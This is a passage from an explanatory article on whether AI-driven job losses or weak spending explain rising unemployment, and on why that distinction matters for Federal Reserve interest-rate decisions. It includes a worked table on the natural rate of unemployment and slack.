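Warsh has asked a task force on productivity and jobs to study these questions and make recommendations by the end of 2026. According to Irwin, its members are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave to work with Anthropic. All three have professional ties to companies that sell AI or invest in it. They may know the technology better than most economists, but those ties could influence their recommendations. Warsh has said the recommendations will have "no bearing" on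 current interest-rate decisions.

### Economists outside the Fed

Outside economists disagree more openly about the cause. The Stanford researchers who studied ADP's payroll records think AI caused part of the decline in young people's employment in jobs exposed to it. Harker, the former Philadelphia Fed president, argues that AI has made beginners more expensive to train. If he is right, lower interest rates would do little to bring back entry-level jobs.

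The Economic Policy Institute attributes graduates' unemployment mainly to weak hiring throughout the economy, which implies that a general recovery in hiring should help them too. Iscenko and Curto Millet, the two Google economists, trace much of the decline in exposed jobs to the Fed's rate increases from March 2022. If they are right, lower rates would revive demand for these workers, the opposite of the situation Cook warned about.

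Some proposals don't depend on settling the dispute. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), published in November by the think tank Equitable Growth, accepts that the pace and size of AI-related job losses are uncertain but argues that governments should already be helping workers. Cook had also said that education and workforce policy might address the problem better than interest rates. Retraining a laid-off programmer can be worthwhile whether she lost her job to AI or to a hiring slump, although she may need it less if the old jobs are likely to return.

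### Why the cause of unemployment matters for interest rates

Cook's warning about rate cuts depends on the idea of slack, which here means unemployed people whom employers would hire if customers spent more. When weak spending causes unemployment, a rate cut encourages spending, and firms can expand by hiring those people without much pressure on prices. When AI has made people's skills less useful, extra spending doesn't restore demand for those skills. Firms compete for the workers they do need, so wages and prices rise. Economists describe the difference with the natural rate of unemployment, roughly the lowest rate the economy can sustain without inflation speeding up. In May, Cook said 4.3 percent unemployment was in line with estimates of this rate. The example below supposes that unemployment rises from there to 5.0 percent.

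| Cause of the rise | Natural rate | Slack | If rate cuts bring unemployment back to 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak spending | 4.3% | 0.7 points | Little extra inflation |
| AI | 5.0% | None | Inflation rises |
| Half of each | 4.65% | 0.35 points | Inflation rises once unemployment falls below 4.65% |

The evidence Cook gave in February doesn't show which of these cases applies to the United States, and she did not claim that it did. Her argument was conditional, and she said only that higher unemployment during a productivity boom might not mean more slack.

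National unemployment was not rising when Cook spoke, and the two signs she cited don't measure slack in the labor market. Job postings for coders fell steeply in 2022 and 2023, when interest rates were rising and technology companies were recovering from overhiring. Graduates were finding jobs more slowly at a time when most employers were hiring little. AI may have contributed to both, but weak demand could produce the same figures. To distinguish the effect of AI from that of weak demand, economists would need to know whether employers would hire these coders and graduates if sales improved.

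Even if AI caused the whole shortfall in coding jobs that Crane and Soto estimated, and nobody affected could do any other work, the natural rate of unemployment would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. Unemployment typically rises by several points in a serious recession, so an increase that small would not rule out rate cuts in one.

AI could also cause unemployment that rate cuts do help with. In November, Warsh described a case in which the huge investments in AI fail to pay off, stock prices fall and the economy slows, leading to "a more notable rise in unemployment", as Rugaber reported. People would then lose their jobs because households and firms were spending less, and their skills would be as useful as before. So to judge whether rate cuts would help, the Fed has to know how AI raised unemployment as well as whether it did.

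So far, the Fed has not faced the choice that Cook described. It cut rates three times at the end of 2025, then left them unchanged in January. In May, Cook favored holding rates steady and said she was prepared to raise them if inflation did not come down. In September, she and her colleagues voted unanimously to raise rates by a quarter of a percentage point, the first increase in three years, to try to bring inflation down sooner. By mid-November, many officials were signaling support for further increases, possibly starting in December.

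Unemployment was falling during those months, so the Fed raised rates without having to decide whether AI had put anyone out of work. It would find that decision hard to avoid if unemployment rose while inflation was still above 2 percent. Officials who blamed weak spending would then have a reason to cut rates, while those who blamed AI's effect on skills would have a reason to wait.
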